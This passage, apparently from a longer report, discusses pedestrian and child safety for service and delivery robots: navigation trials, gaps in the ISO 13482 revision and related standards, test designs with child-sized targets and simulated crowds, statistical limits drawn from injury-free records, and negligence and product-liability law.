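A circular margin large enough to allow for someone speeding up or slowing down also takes up space at the sides, where the person may be unlikely to go. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces the circle with an ellipse that follows the direction of recent prediction errors. This can free some of the sidewalk, but a child who suddenly turns sideways leaves the ellipse sooner than the circle.

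### Who took part in the 2026 trials

Two trials at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan tested robots steered by social forces with real pedestrians. In both, a person and a robot approached each other in a hallway 3.2 m wide.

In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) compared the usual distance-based force with one based on the time left before a collision, using 480 passes with 22 men and 10 women aged 23 to 41. The time-based version kept an average minimum distance of 0.99 m, compared with 0.73 m for the distance-based one. People rated it more comfortable, and it also moved more slowly near them. A robot that a trained operator steered at a constant 1.4 m/s was rated more comfortable than either version, possibly because it moved more smoothly.

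Jafari, Tsai and Liu tested whether prediction improves such a robot. Ten men with an average age of 22.9, recruited through a mechanical engineering department, made 200 passes. The robot predicted their positions over the next two seconds by assuming constant velocity. Prediction made no statistically significant difference to the men's ratings and little difference to the measured distances and times. The result does not show that prediction is useless in a crowd, because there is little need for it in a hallway with one cooperative adult who starts about 30 m away.

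The ten men had also agreed to meet the robot, and most had dealt with mobile robots before. They were told to react to it as if it were a bicycle on a sidewalk. Some felt less comfortable when the time-based version nearly stopped in front of them, because they took this for hesitation, though nearly stopping would have been right with a toddler in the hallway.

Neither trial included children, and asking a three-year-old to run at a moving robot would be hard to justify. But a company could measure prediction errors without moving the robot. With parents' consent, it could park the robot beside a playground path, have it predict where passing children will go, and compare the predictions with where the children actually went. The errors would probably be larger around a moving robot, because children might chase it.

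## What safety standards require for people who are not users

Robot makers can choose their own safety margins, slow zones and assumptions about how fast children run. Makers of similar robots may choose very differently, and pedestrians cannot tell a cautious design from a careless one. Safety standards are meant to narrow these differences, but the main international standard for robots outside factories focuses on the people who buy and use the robots.

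### What a standard is and when it binds

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) quotes a definition of standards as "consensus-based agreed-upon ways of doing things". Many robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its robotics committee, TC 299, starts with a working draft. National bodies later comment and vote on a fuller draft, then vote on a final draft before ISO publishes the standard.

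In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a manufacturer can ignore every recommendation and still claim to comply.

Unlike legislation, ISO standards are voluntary, according to *Analysis of the Impact of Human–Cobot Collaborative Manufacturing Implementation*. A standard becomes binding when a law, a contract or a permit requires it. For example, a city could allow only robots that meet a particular standard on its sidewalks. Complying with a standard also doesn't give a company immunity from its legal obligations, according to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), the British edition of an ISO standard.

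### ISO 13482 and its revision

ISO 13482 is the ISO standard most relevant to robots on sidewalks and in malls. ISO (2019) describes it as the first safety standard for service robots. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", which include mobile servants, devices that physically assist someone and machines that carry people. The hazards it lists include the robot making wrong decisions and people failing to notice the robot.

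Some of the protections the standard requires help only the user, not people passing by. For example, BSI's consumer brochure *Personal care robots* tells readers to expect clear warnings about weight limits and power supply, a detailed manual and marked controls.

A second edition is close to completion. National bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue page for the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still listed it as awaiting formal approval. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one, and the final wording may differ from the 2024 draft.

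ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft from that vote, covers robots for personal and professional service. A mall's security robot fits this description better than "personal care". The draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), and even Serve's 11 mph model is under that limit. The limit only defines the draft's scope. It is not a safe speed near people, because a robot that reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s² would need almost 9 m to stop from 20 km/h.

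Several other limits on the scope affect public spaces:

- The draft has no requirements for taking part in road traffic. It could apply to the brakes and battery of the Starship robot that ran a red light in Tallinn, but it would not tell the maker when the robot may enter a crossing.
- It leaves self-driving electric cargo vehicles to another standard, IEC 63281-2-2. A sidewalk delivery robot is electric, drives itself and carries cargo, so its maker might have to work out which of the two applies.
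- Cleaning robots also have their own standards, which probably removes machines like the two that researchers filmed in the Ulm underpass.
- It excludes toys, and robots for military or "public force" use. The same patrol robot could be covered when a mall runs it and exempt when the police do.
- It does not apply to robots built before its publication, so it would not cover the thousands already on the streets.

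### Collisions, decisions and awareness

Within its scope, the draft has clauses on three hazards that matter to bystanders: collisions, wrong autonomous decisions and actions, and people not noticing the robot. In the second, the hardware works but the robot does the wrong thing, such as veering into a bus shelter. The third is common even with large machines, since about 9% of pedestrians in Ulm never looked at the cleaning robots.

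The clauses on decisions and awareness both present remedies in the usual order. Each ends with verification and validation, which check whether the maker has met the requirements.

The draft's definitions leave important decisions to the manufacturer. A "hazardous speed" is one that creates an unacceptable risk, a "hazardous force" is defined the same way, and an "allowed contact" is any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits. An inspector who measures a robot's speed therefore cannot tell whether it is hazardous without first judging which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer makes that judgment in its risk assessment, but a parent might disagree with it.

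The draft relies on ISO 13855, which supplies the 1.6 m/s walking speed for calculating separation distances, and ISO 15534, which gives body measurements for designing machines. In a footnote to these references, it requires anyone using their figures to consider whether they suit "the intended users of the robot, especially for elderly people and children".

This warning is useful because young children can run much faster than 1.6 m/s. But the maker only has to consider the question, not use a higher speed. The footnote also refers to "the intended users of the robot". A toddler passing a delivery robot on the sidewalk is not an intended user, so a maker could keep 1.6 m/s and still comply with the footnote. Changing the phrase to "anyone who may be near the robot" would cover bystanders too.

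The draft includes no such warning for ISO 13854, which covers gaps that can crush parts of the body, or for ISO 13857, which covers how far arms and legs can reach into dangerous places, although a child's fingers can fit into gaps that are too narrow for an adult's.

### The case that the standard overlooks public spaces

Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the 2014 edition lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. In their view, it treats the hazards of a street as the same as those of a home or office, and so leaves out crowds, social norms and people's misbehavior toward robots.

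*Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) describes an imagined airport scene that shows why crowds need separate treatment. A humanoid carrying luggage follows its owner's powered wheelchair. When somebody blocks the way, the humanoid politely touches the person's shoulder. The person turns abruptly and knocks it off balance. It throws its arms forward to steady itself and hits a passerby. The arm yields on contact, which protects the passerby but sends the robot spinning toward the wheelchair. The wheelchair jerks out of the way to protect its occupant and rolls over an older person's foot.

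The scene is contrived, but an engineer could defend what each machine does. A risk assessment that covers only one robot and one person at a time would probably miss the result.

Salvini and colleagues also argue that contact in a dense crowd is unavoidable, and may even be desirable if it lets the robot move with the flow. This is hard to accept for a rigid 60 kg machine, because a light push can knock over a toddler or a frail person. If a robot cannot cross a crowd without touching people, a standard could require it to wait, or could permit contact only by robots that are soft and slow enough to do no harm. The definition of "allowed contact" leaves that choice to each manufacturer.

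The revision directly addresses little of this criticism. The main changes it lists are a new structure, the removal of robots that carry people, cybersecurity and data protection, the use of elevators, and fuller treatment of wearable robots. None of the clause headings mentions crowds, social norms or misbehavior. The clauses on autonomous decisions and on awareness take up about a page each, while wearable robots, which mainly endanger the wearer, get about ten pages. Page counts are a crude measure, but these suggest that the committee focused more on wearers than on bystanders.

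The committee can partly defend the draft. It follows ISO 12100, which requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For more than a decade, researchers have documented children blocking and hitting robots, so a diligent maker would consider that behavior. The draft also has a clause on mental stress, which could cover a robot that comes uncomfortably close to people.

But a maker that has never watched children around a robot could fill in its risk assessment under these headings without thinking of a group surrounding the machine. A short mandatory list of situations would fix this with little extra work. It could include people surrounding, following, lifting or riding on the robot, and the robot stopping on the only ramp off the street.

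The list should also include hazards from the robot's surroundings. *Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments* notes that robot standards seldom consider them. The draft covers environmental conditions and the sensing of travel surfaces, but hazards can be as specific as the glass shelters in Chicago and the railroad tracks in Miami.

### Whose movements count as normal

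Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, makes a broader objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety depends on the interaction between robot and person rather than being a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what the person does and the person changes what the robot perceives and does next. The revised standard acknowledges hazards such as unpredictability and wrong autonomous decisions, but Lee says it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the hazards this interaction creates.

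Lee writes about the home, but the point also applies on the street. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot stopped for a family, who then gathered round it and blocked the sidewalk. The robot would have passed a test that measured only stopping distance.

Enforcement is a job for governments and courts, and no ISO standard can provide it. The 2024 draft has subclauses on verification for most of its hazards, a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, and an example of how to evaluate braking distance. But it seems to lack a test in which the person reacts to the robot. A dummy on rails can imitate a child running past, but it won't change direction to follow the robot or hug it.

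Lee also asks whose way of walking sets the baseline and who decides which risks are acceptable. A committee makes these value judgments whether or not it acknowledges them. For example, using 1.6 m/s without adjustment means designing for walking adults, which leaves out children who run.

Who sits on a committee affects such choices. Novanta, a robot component maker that helps write a standard for balancing robots, describes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* how manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts meet for several days to debate the wording. Lee points out that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups working on ISO 13482. Children and passersby are even less likely to be, since they are not customers and have no trade association. Consumer groups, disability organizations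 and pediatricians could represent them.

According to the draft's introduction, hazards depend on the robot, its task and how closely it works with people, so the same protective measures will not suit every machine. That is a good reason to let makers choose their measures, but a weaker reason to let each of them choose which people to protect.

### Other standards, published and in progress

In the United States and Canada, makers can also use ANSI/CAN/UL 3300, a standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It covers "ordinary" persons, children and people with disabilities. Electrical safety standards generally use "ordinary person" for anyone without training in a machine's hazards, including people who only happen to be near it. If UL 3300 uses the term this way, it covers bystanders as well as users, so its scope is a better starting point than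 ISO's "intended users". But covering bystanders does not by itself determine how fast a robot may pass a child.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets international standards for electrical equipment, has a draft standard for household robots, IEC 63682. Homes have bystanders too, such as a neighbor's toddler who has never seen the robot. A humanoid that leaves the house to fetch a parcel would also meet people on the sidewalk, and a standard written for homes may not cover them.

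ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, a page on an anonymous website, describes it as a standard for "industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability" that is already in place. Novanta reports, more believably, that work began in July 2025 and the experts are still debating draft language. Because the standard is for industrial sites, it would not cover a humanoid performing for families in a park, like the Unitree G1 that kicked a boy in Xinjiang.

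Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* summarizes an IEEE study group's call for new ways to test how humanoids balance and fall. Such tests could later help bystanders, since a reliable fall test would be as useful in a mall as in a warehouse. But the study group's report is a roadmap and sets no requirements.

Governments may set safety guidelines for humanoids before ISO does. 김 (2026), in *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응*, reports that the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement and other bodies have begun drafting safety guidelines and verification criteria for humanoids. South Korea plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027, so the guidelines may have to be ready within months. Prather told The Robot Report that standards organizations used to wait until robots had reached the market, but that humanoids are developing too quickly for that.

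ISO 25874 is a working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* defines industrial settings as workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, whereas service robots can be used with people of "any age or ability", the most inclusive description of people in any of these ISO documents. That wording may have limited effect because ISO 25874 will be a type-B standard, which covers a safety topic across many machines. ISO 13482 is a type-C standard, which covers one kind of machine and takes precedence wherever the two differ. A weaker rule about children in ISO 13482 could therefore override a stronger one in ISO 25874.

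ISO 4448, an intelligent transport standard, is the only one of these standards designed specifically for robots in public areas. ASN's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR)*, the Part 1 entry in the catalogue of Senegal's standards body, includes wheeled and walking machines that carry people or goods close to bystanders on sidewalks and at the curb. Part 1 is an overview, so a maker cannot pass or fail it. The series is still a natural place for rules about curb ramps, crossings and right of way, which ISO 13482 omits or covers only in general terms.

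The table compares the ISO documents and adds the industrial standard ISO 10218-2 as a contrast.

| Document | Scope | Bystanders | Numerical limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots up to 20 km/h | People's failure to notice the robot is a listed hazard | No agreed injury limits for impacts | Published |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots up to 20 km/h; nothing on road traffic | Clauses on collisions and awareness; warning about children refers to users | "Hazardous" speed and force depend on the risk | Final draft in June 2026 |
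| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Industrial robot applications | Excludes the public | Contact limits, as guidance | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Industrial sites only | Not settled | In drafting |
| ISO 25874 | Rules common to industrial and service robots | People of any age or ability | Not settled | Working draft in April 2026 |
| ISO 4448, Part 1 | Robots on sidewalks and at the curb | Explicitly mentioned | None | Overview only |

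The standard with the most detailed contact limits excludes the public, and the documents that apply to public spaces have no comparable limits.

### Process or numbers

ISO 13482 mainly prescribes a process in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and checks the result. The manufacturer has wide freedom in how it checks. According to *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods*, BSI's page about ISO's companion guide to testing, the manufacturer selects the tests and their settings from its own risk assessment, and may decide that tests outside the guide are acceptable.

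Robots differ so much that one limit would fit few of them. A speed of 0.5 m/s might be too fast for a hard-edged machine passing a nursery door but needlessly slow for a padded one in an empty corridor at night. A fixed limit can also discourage better designs, such as a soft shell that makes a slightly higher speed safer.

The evidence was also thin. ISO (2014) cautioned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognized data on pain or injury limits for impacts such as collisions. Findings also differed between studies. Salvini and colleagues describe research on robot arms that found injuries unavoidable above a mass of 16 kg, which implied that such robots should nearly stop near people. They also describe tests where robots of 80 to 200 kg hit dummies of six- and ten-year-olds at up to 1.66 m/s, with a low probability of even minor injury. Under the first result, a 25 kg Starship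 robot should barely move around pedestrians, while under the second, a K5 could patrol at its normal speed.

Another danger of numerical limits is that people apply them to groups other than the one they came from. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, researchers limited a robot arm's torque to 25 Nm at a reach of 0.8 m, which gives a collision force of 31.25 N. They compared this with the 65 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the face and concluded that working close to the arm was safe. The margin is generous and the conclusion may well be right, but the industrial limits come from healthy adults, and readers can't tell that from the 65 N figure alone.

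A numerical limit is easier for outsiders to check than a process. In the same example, anyone can divide 25 by 0.8 and compare the result with 65. Two honest teams can follow the same process and reach different answers, depending on whether they picture an alert adult or a two-year-old in front of the robot.

A maker that decides what risk is acceptable is partly deciding for strangers, and it also has a conflict of interest. The maker and its customers lose time when the robot slows down, while the risk of going faster falls on people who gain nothing from the delivery. Paez-Granados and Billard argue that regulators should certify mobile robots before deployment, using factual risk data and agreed levels of risk for pedestrians. *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians* proposes a method that could supply such data. The method identifies where a robot would touch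 a bystander, estimates the injury, and recommends changes to the robot's design and control.

The shortage of data is a weaker excuse than it was in 2014. There are too few crash tests with dummies to fix an exact injury threshold, but they clearly rule out hitting a child's head at 3 m/s, and the sprint times of kindergarten children show that an assumed approach speed of 1.6 m/s is too low for them. The draft takes figures for adults from standards such as ISO 13855, but makers are only asked to consider whether those figures fit children.

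A standard can combine the two approaches by fixing the numbers that describe people and leaving the robot's design open. For example, it could require a robot to have stopped before a person approaching at 3 m/s from any visible direction touches it. Makers could comply with stronger brakes, longer-range sensors or a lower speed. A maker with a good reason to assume a slower approach, such as a site that never admits children, could do so if it published the reason. The ISO draft already allows departures from its measures when a risk assessment justifies them, so this would need no new procedure.

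The committee would still have to choose the running speed that the rule assumes for a child. An assumed speed of 3 m/s protects a typical three-year-old running at full speed, but a typical six-year-old can reach nearly 4 m/s. The higher figure protects more children but makes robots slower or keeps them off narrow sidewalks. The committee cannot choose between the two on engineering grounds, but publishing the figure would at least let parents and cities see which children the standard does not protect.

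## Testing a robot for encounters with children

A company that calls its robot safe around children should be able to show it, but testers cannot let toddlers run at a moving robot. The evidence has to come from dummies, simulated people, adult volunteers, low-risk studies with children, and records from robots already on the street. Each source leaves out something important about real children, so a convincing safety claim needs several of them.

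### Bench tests

The technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 (ISO, 2020) describes ways to check a robot against ISO 13482. For mobile robots, the tests measure what a collision would do to a person, how far from an obstacle the robot stops, how it limits its speed near one, and whether it stays upright on slopes and steps. Testers use dummies instead of people where they can. They may also disconnect an obstacle sensor for a collision test, which shows what would happen if the robot failed to detect a child.

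Such tests isolate one function at a time, and other engineers can repeat them. By default they are run indoors, at 10 to 30 °C on a floor with good grip, although the report calls for worst-case conditions where applicable. The report's clause on autonomous decisions contains only one specific test, for object identification. The report gives pass criteria for the collision test, but for the tests of stopping distance and object identification it gives only a principle, an apparatus and a procedure. The manufacturer also chooses the tests and their settings, so it could measure stopping distance with an adult-sized obstacle and never try a smaller one.

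ISO warns that few laboratories had tried the methods by 2020. Nobody had run a formal round-robin test, in which several laboratories test the same machine to see whether their results agree.

### Child-sized targets

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, already tests how cars respond to a child running into the road. It uses a soft dummy the size of a seven-year-old on a low moving platform, which comes out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). The test car approaches at up to 60 km/h, timed so that the middle of its front would hit the dummy if the car did not brake. Under the scoring rules of the early 2020s, a car approaching at up to 40 km/h earned points in proportion to the speed it lost before impact. A faster car had to slow by at least 20 km/h to earn points.

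A robot test can copy this layout, but the target representing the child needs to move faster. If the hiding place is 1.5 m from the robot's path, the robot has 1.1 seconds to react and stop for a target moving at 1.4 m/s, but only half a second for a three-year-old running at 3 m/s.

The scoring should also change so that a robot fails if it is still moving when it touches the target. Partial credit for slowing down is reasonable for cars, because a slower impact can save a life. But in the 2022 crash tests, slowing the robot from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s did not make the child dummy's fall any less harmful.

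The test equipment can also distort the result. If the robot's laser scanner detects the platform or its tow cable, the robot may stop for that instead of the figure on top, so the platform and cable must stay below the beam. Camera software may recognize a foam figure more or less often than it recognizes a child, so the company also needs to measure how often the software misses real children in images. A self-propelled platform can make the figure chase the robot, but can't make it crouch or grab the antenna.

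### Simulated crowds that make way

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight without putting anyone at risk, but the results depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. Mavrogiannis and colleagues showed this with a robot that had no sensors.

Simulated robots crossed a circle 6 m wide among 5 to 49 simulated people, with 100 random starting arrangements for each crowd size. In one version, the people followed ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a rule under which each party does half the work of avoiding a collision. A robot without sensors reached its goal sooner than a robot that also followed ORCA. When the people followed the social force model instead, the robot without sensors collided in more than 70% of cases.

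Its good result in the first crowd therefore came largely from pedestrians making way. A test in which simulated people always make way cannot show what a planner that relies on this will do when a child does not. Mavrogiannis and colleagues found that most recent studies used ORCA for both training and testing. They also point out that crowd simulators usually make everyone follow the same rules and know where everyone else is, unlike a child chasing a ball. The social force crowd was a harder test, but its model still pushes people away from the robot.

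Later simulators have more variety, though mostly not the kind that children would add. *TAGA* (2025) criticizes existing crowd benchmarks for using identical pedestrians with one preferred speed, and adds social groups. *SocialNav* (2025) introduces nine photorealistic scenes, including parks and streets, with digital people placed at random. Realistic images help test a robot's cameras but don't make the people move realistically.

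*HuNavSim* (2023) comes closer by simulating people who can be surprised, curious, scared or threatening. A curious person walks slowly up to the robot and by default loses interest after 30 seconds. A threatening one blocks its way by walking in front of it. These are useful tests, but the family in Pittsburgh stayed longer than 30 seconds, and an excited child may run. A developer can change the settings but needs observations of children to choose the new values.

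Software can also write the scenarios. *SocRATES* (Marpally, Goyal and Soh, 2024) turns a short description of a situation into a detailed simulated encounter, which could make it easy to produce hundreds of scenes with children. However, the software infers the pedestrians' paths from text, so someone still has to check those paths against how children really move.

Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for proving there are none. If the robot hits a simulated child who runs out from behind a planter, engineers have a fault to fix. But even a robot that passes every simulated test may still hit a real child who behaves in a way the engineers didn't simulate.

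### How a guess becomes a safety result

The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes a "shield" for a self-driving car in a parking lot, which is software that overrides the accelerator and brake when the risk of hitting a pedestrian is too high. Calculating that risk requires a model of how pedestrians move.

The model is a random walk. At each time step, it draws the pedestrian's velocity along each of two axes from a bell curve centered on zero. The standard deviation, which sets how widely the velocities vary, is 1 m/s for older people, 2 m/s for adults and 3 m/s for children. The thesis gives no source for these numbers, but they affect when the car brakes. The table shows their effect over one step, assuming for illustration that a step lasts half a second.

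| Pedestrian | Standard deviation | Chance of moving at least 1.5 m toward the car's path in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Older person | 1 m/s | 0.1% |
| Adult | 2 m/s | 7% |
| Child | 3 m/s | 16% |

If the shield braked whenever this chance exceeded 5%, it would brake for the adult and the child, but with a 10% limit it would brake only for the child. The real shield looks several steps ahead and compares each action with the safest one available, but its probabilities come from the same three numbers. Because the model describes only movement, the older person gets the smallest margin despite being more easily injured than the adult.

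The pedestrians also have no momentum, since the model picks a new random direction at every step. A child running straight at 3 m/s covers 6 m in two seconds. With half-second steps, a child in the model has about a 2% chance of getting that far in a particular direction. With steps of a tenth of a second, the same child's chance falls to about four in a million.

Cano Córdoba acknowledges the missing momentum and argues that pedestrians' low speeds reduce the problem. But the value for children implies an average speed of about 3.8 m/s, which is roughly how fast a six-year-old sprints. Another shield in the thesis is meant to guarantee safety even if pedestrians behave in the worst possible way. It assumes that they move at most 1 m in half a second (2 m/s), which is slower than the average three-year-old ran in the kindergarten sprint study.

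The parking-lot test ran for 20 seconds in each of 20 random arrangements of pedestrians. The car stayed an average of 4.07 m from the nearest pedestrian with the shield alone and 4.20 m with an ordinary automatic emergency brake. The shield's main advantage was a smoother ride. The model has a setting for children, but the results include no collision counts and do not separate children from adults, so they can't support a claim about children.

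A developer can avoid this problem by taking speeds from measurements, repeating the simulation with a range of values and time steps, and publishing the worst result along with the average. If the robot is safe around children with a setting of 2 m/s but not with 3 m/s, a city deciding on a permit needs to know that.

### What the published guidelines cover

Researchers who study how robots move among people have tried to agree on common tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 example scenarios, such as meeting someone head-on, passing through a narrow doorway and crossing a crowd. None mentions a child, and the closest to an encounter with one is the blind corner, where the person is simply going the other way.

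The guidelines say that a robot might drive more slowly in a daycare than in an office, and they call for tests with erratic, uncooperative people. Of the nine benchmarks that Francis and colleagues compared, five did not test unusual cases, two covered them through random variation, and coverage in the other two was undecided or unspecified.

The recommended metrics include the number of collisions with people, the smallest distance to a person and the shortest time to a collision if everyone keeps moving in a straight line. None is broken down by age. A brush against an adult's shoe and a blow to a toddler's head each count as one collision. A robot that waits for a child to move away scores worse on other metrics, such as the time to reach the goal and the time spent standing still.

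The guidelines are meant for comparing research, and these metrics are reasonable for that purpose. A company that wants to use the metrics as evidence about children should report them separately for child-sized people, record the speed and body part at every contact, and not count waiting as a failure.

A recent benchmark has the same limits. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran a wheeled robot 320 times among 30 volunteers aged 20 to 40. The robot moved at up to 0.6 m/s and the people mostly walked at 0.4 to 1 m/s. Seven runs ended in a collision with a person, even though motion-capture cameras gave the robot everyone's position, which removed the risk of failing to detect someone. In the "curious person" scenario, a volunteer kept blocking the robot from about 50 cm away, but most curious children would come closer.

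In another scenario, one of the eight control programs failed four of its five runs because it stopped at a narrow corner just as a pedestrian appeared. If the pedestrian had been a toddler, stopping might have been the right choice.

Such tests often use slow pedestrians. *SAATT Nav* (2026), an evaluation of navigation software for wheelchairs, has someone cross in front of the wheelchair at 0.4 to 0.8 m/s, about half an adult's normal walking pace.

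### Studies with real children

People who work with a robot every day are poor substitutes for strangers in tests. Francis and colleagues relay reports of robots that hit visitors after running for a long time around their developers without incident. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. Adult testers should therefore be people who have never encountered the robot, though they still won't move like children.

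Researchers can run studies with children when the risk is low, as in the Kyoto experiment on robot anger. For any study with people, Francis and colleagues recommend informed consent, privacy protection, ethics review where required, and a person or separate safety system that can stop the robot.

A parent gives permission for a child to take part in a study, and researchers normally also ask the child and stop if the child wants to. A three-year-old cannot judge the danger, so the study has to be safe regardless of the parent's permission. US federal research rules generally allow a study that offers a child no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal, meaning roughly the level of risk the child faces in everyday life. A company testing its own product with its own money may not be subject to those rules, but it could follow them anyway.

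A cautious study could begin with the parked robot suggested earlier for measuring prediction errors. The researchers could then drive a padded robot at 0.2 m/s while an adult holds a stop button. They would learn how fast children approach, where they put their hands and whether they follow the robot. Simulators lack this information. The study would not show whether the robot can stop in time from 1.5 m/s, and researchers should not ask parents to let their children take part in a test of that.

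The same company may not need parents' permission to send the robot past a playground at full speed the next day. An ethics board would ask for evidence that the children would be safe, and a city could ask for the same evidence before issuing a permit.

### Counting encounters on the street

Some problems will appear only after launch. A company can limit the harm by starting with a few slow robots under close remote supervision, away from schools, and extending the service in stages. It should suspend the service if a moving robot touches a child. It should also log hard braking and every time someone comes inside the protective separation distance, because these events are far more frequent than injuries and can reveal a fault sooner. An independent reviewer needs to check video from fixed cameras for children the robot failed to detect.

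A clean record says less about children than it seems to. The 3/*n* rule, applied earlier to Starship's tests, shows why. If each encounter has a chance *p* of causing an injury, the chance of no injuries in *n* independent encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This probability falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so a true rate above 3/*n* would produce no injuries less than 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to a million encounters without an injury, using illustrative values for the share that involve children.

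| Encounters | Number | Upper limit on the injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 3 per million |
| Children (5% of encounters) | 50,000 | 60 per million |
| Children running out from a hiding place (1% of those) | 500 | 6,000 per million |

The limit for children is 20 times the limit for everyone. To lower the children's limit to 3 per million, the company would need 20 million encounters without injuring a child.

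Even these limits are optimistic. If the same 200 children pass the robot every school day, their encounters are not independent, because the children get used to the robot. If the company hears of only one injury in ten, the limit for children rises from 60 to 600 per million. After a major software update, the earlier encounters may no longer show how the robot behaves.

The last row of the table shows why staged tests are worth doing. A company can run a child-sized foam target out from a hiding place 500 times in a week or two and learn about as much about that situation as it would from a million encounters on the street, without putting a child at risk.

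### A complete test case

The numbers below are illustrative, but a tester could use them as they stand.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Target | Soft figure 95 cm tall, the size of a small three-year-old, with moving legs, on a platform too low for the robot's scanner to detect |
| Hiding place | Solid panel 1.3 m high and 3 m long, standing in for a parked car; its near side is 1.5 m from the edge of the robot's path |
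| Robot | Carries its maximum load and approaches at its normal speed; a curb on the far side prevents it from giving the panel more room |
| Movement | Target leaves the end of the panel at 3 m/s, straight across the path, when the robot's front is between 0 and 1.5 m short of the crossing point; a computer picks the distance at random |
| Conditions | Level, wet paving; half the runs in daylight and half at 10 lux, about the level of a lit street at night; the target's clothes vary and include dark gray |
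| Repetitions | 300 runs in each light, plus 60 runs without a target, mixed in at random |
| Pass | In every run with a target, the robot is at rest before any contact and stays at rest until the area within 1 m has been clear for three seconds; in every run without one, it gets past the panel within 30 seconds |

The target reaches the robot's path half a second after it comes into view. A robot that reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is traveling at 0.6 m/s or less. If it arrives at 1.5 m/s, it is still moving at 0.9 m/s when the target reaches its path. To pass reliably, the robot has to slow down for the panel before the target comes into view. This requirement is stricter than the earlier speed limit for doorways, which allowed a child to run into the side of a moving robot.

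The test includes runs without a target because a robot that refused to move would otherwise pass. Testers should also replace the panel with a van, a hedge or a row of trash cans in some runs, so that developers can't train the robot to recognize the test.

With 300 runs and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate in that light is 1%. Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 runs as a rule of thumb for real robots, but 30 runs without a failure would leave the limit at about 10%. The five runs per combination that Trepella and colleagues used would leave it at 45%. So few runs can reveal large differences between two programs, but they can't rule out a one-in-ten chance of hitting a child who runs out, which is far too high. At five minutes each, all 660 runs would take 55 hours, which is manageable for a company with hundreds of robots.

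The 1% figure applies only to upright children of about this size, running at this speed from this kind of hiding place. A robot could pass all 660 runs and still drive into a child lying below its scanner's beam, so that case needs a separate test.

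## Who is liable when a bystander is hurt

Someone injured by a robot has to find out who is liable and prove it. Courts have decided very few cases about robots in pedestrian spaces, so lawyers reason from older cases about cars, trains and bakery trucks.

### Negligence and product liability

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The injured person (the claimant) has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known account of reasonable care in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Under his formula, a defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost B was lower than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

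B < P · L

Slowing down at a doorway adds about 2.4 seconds to a delivery robot's trip. If the robot passes 20 doorways per delivery and its time costs $10 an hour, the precaution costs about 13 cents per delivery. If a serious injury to a child costs $500,000, slowing down is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least one such injury in about 3.75 million deliveries. Nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate how often it would prevent one, so each side's expert would probably offer a different figure. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows which facts the two sides would dispute.

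Product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than the defendant's conduct. The claimant must show that the robot was defective, meaning it was less safe than the law entitles people to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. US law recognizes manufacturing defects, such as a loose sensor bracket on one robot; design defects, which affect the whole fleet; and inadequate warnings.

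Bystanders can bring such claims too. In Elmore v. American Motors (1969), a Rambler crossed the road and hit another car, allegedly because its drive shaft had come loose. California's Supreme Court ruled that the people in the other car could sue the Rambler's maker and dealer, although they had bought nothing from either. The court reasoned that bystanders may deserve even more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product and choose a reputable brand. A family passing a robot in a mall likewise can't inspect it beforehand or choose its brand.

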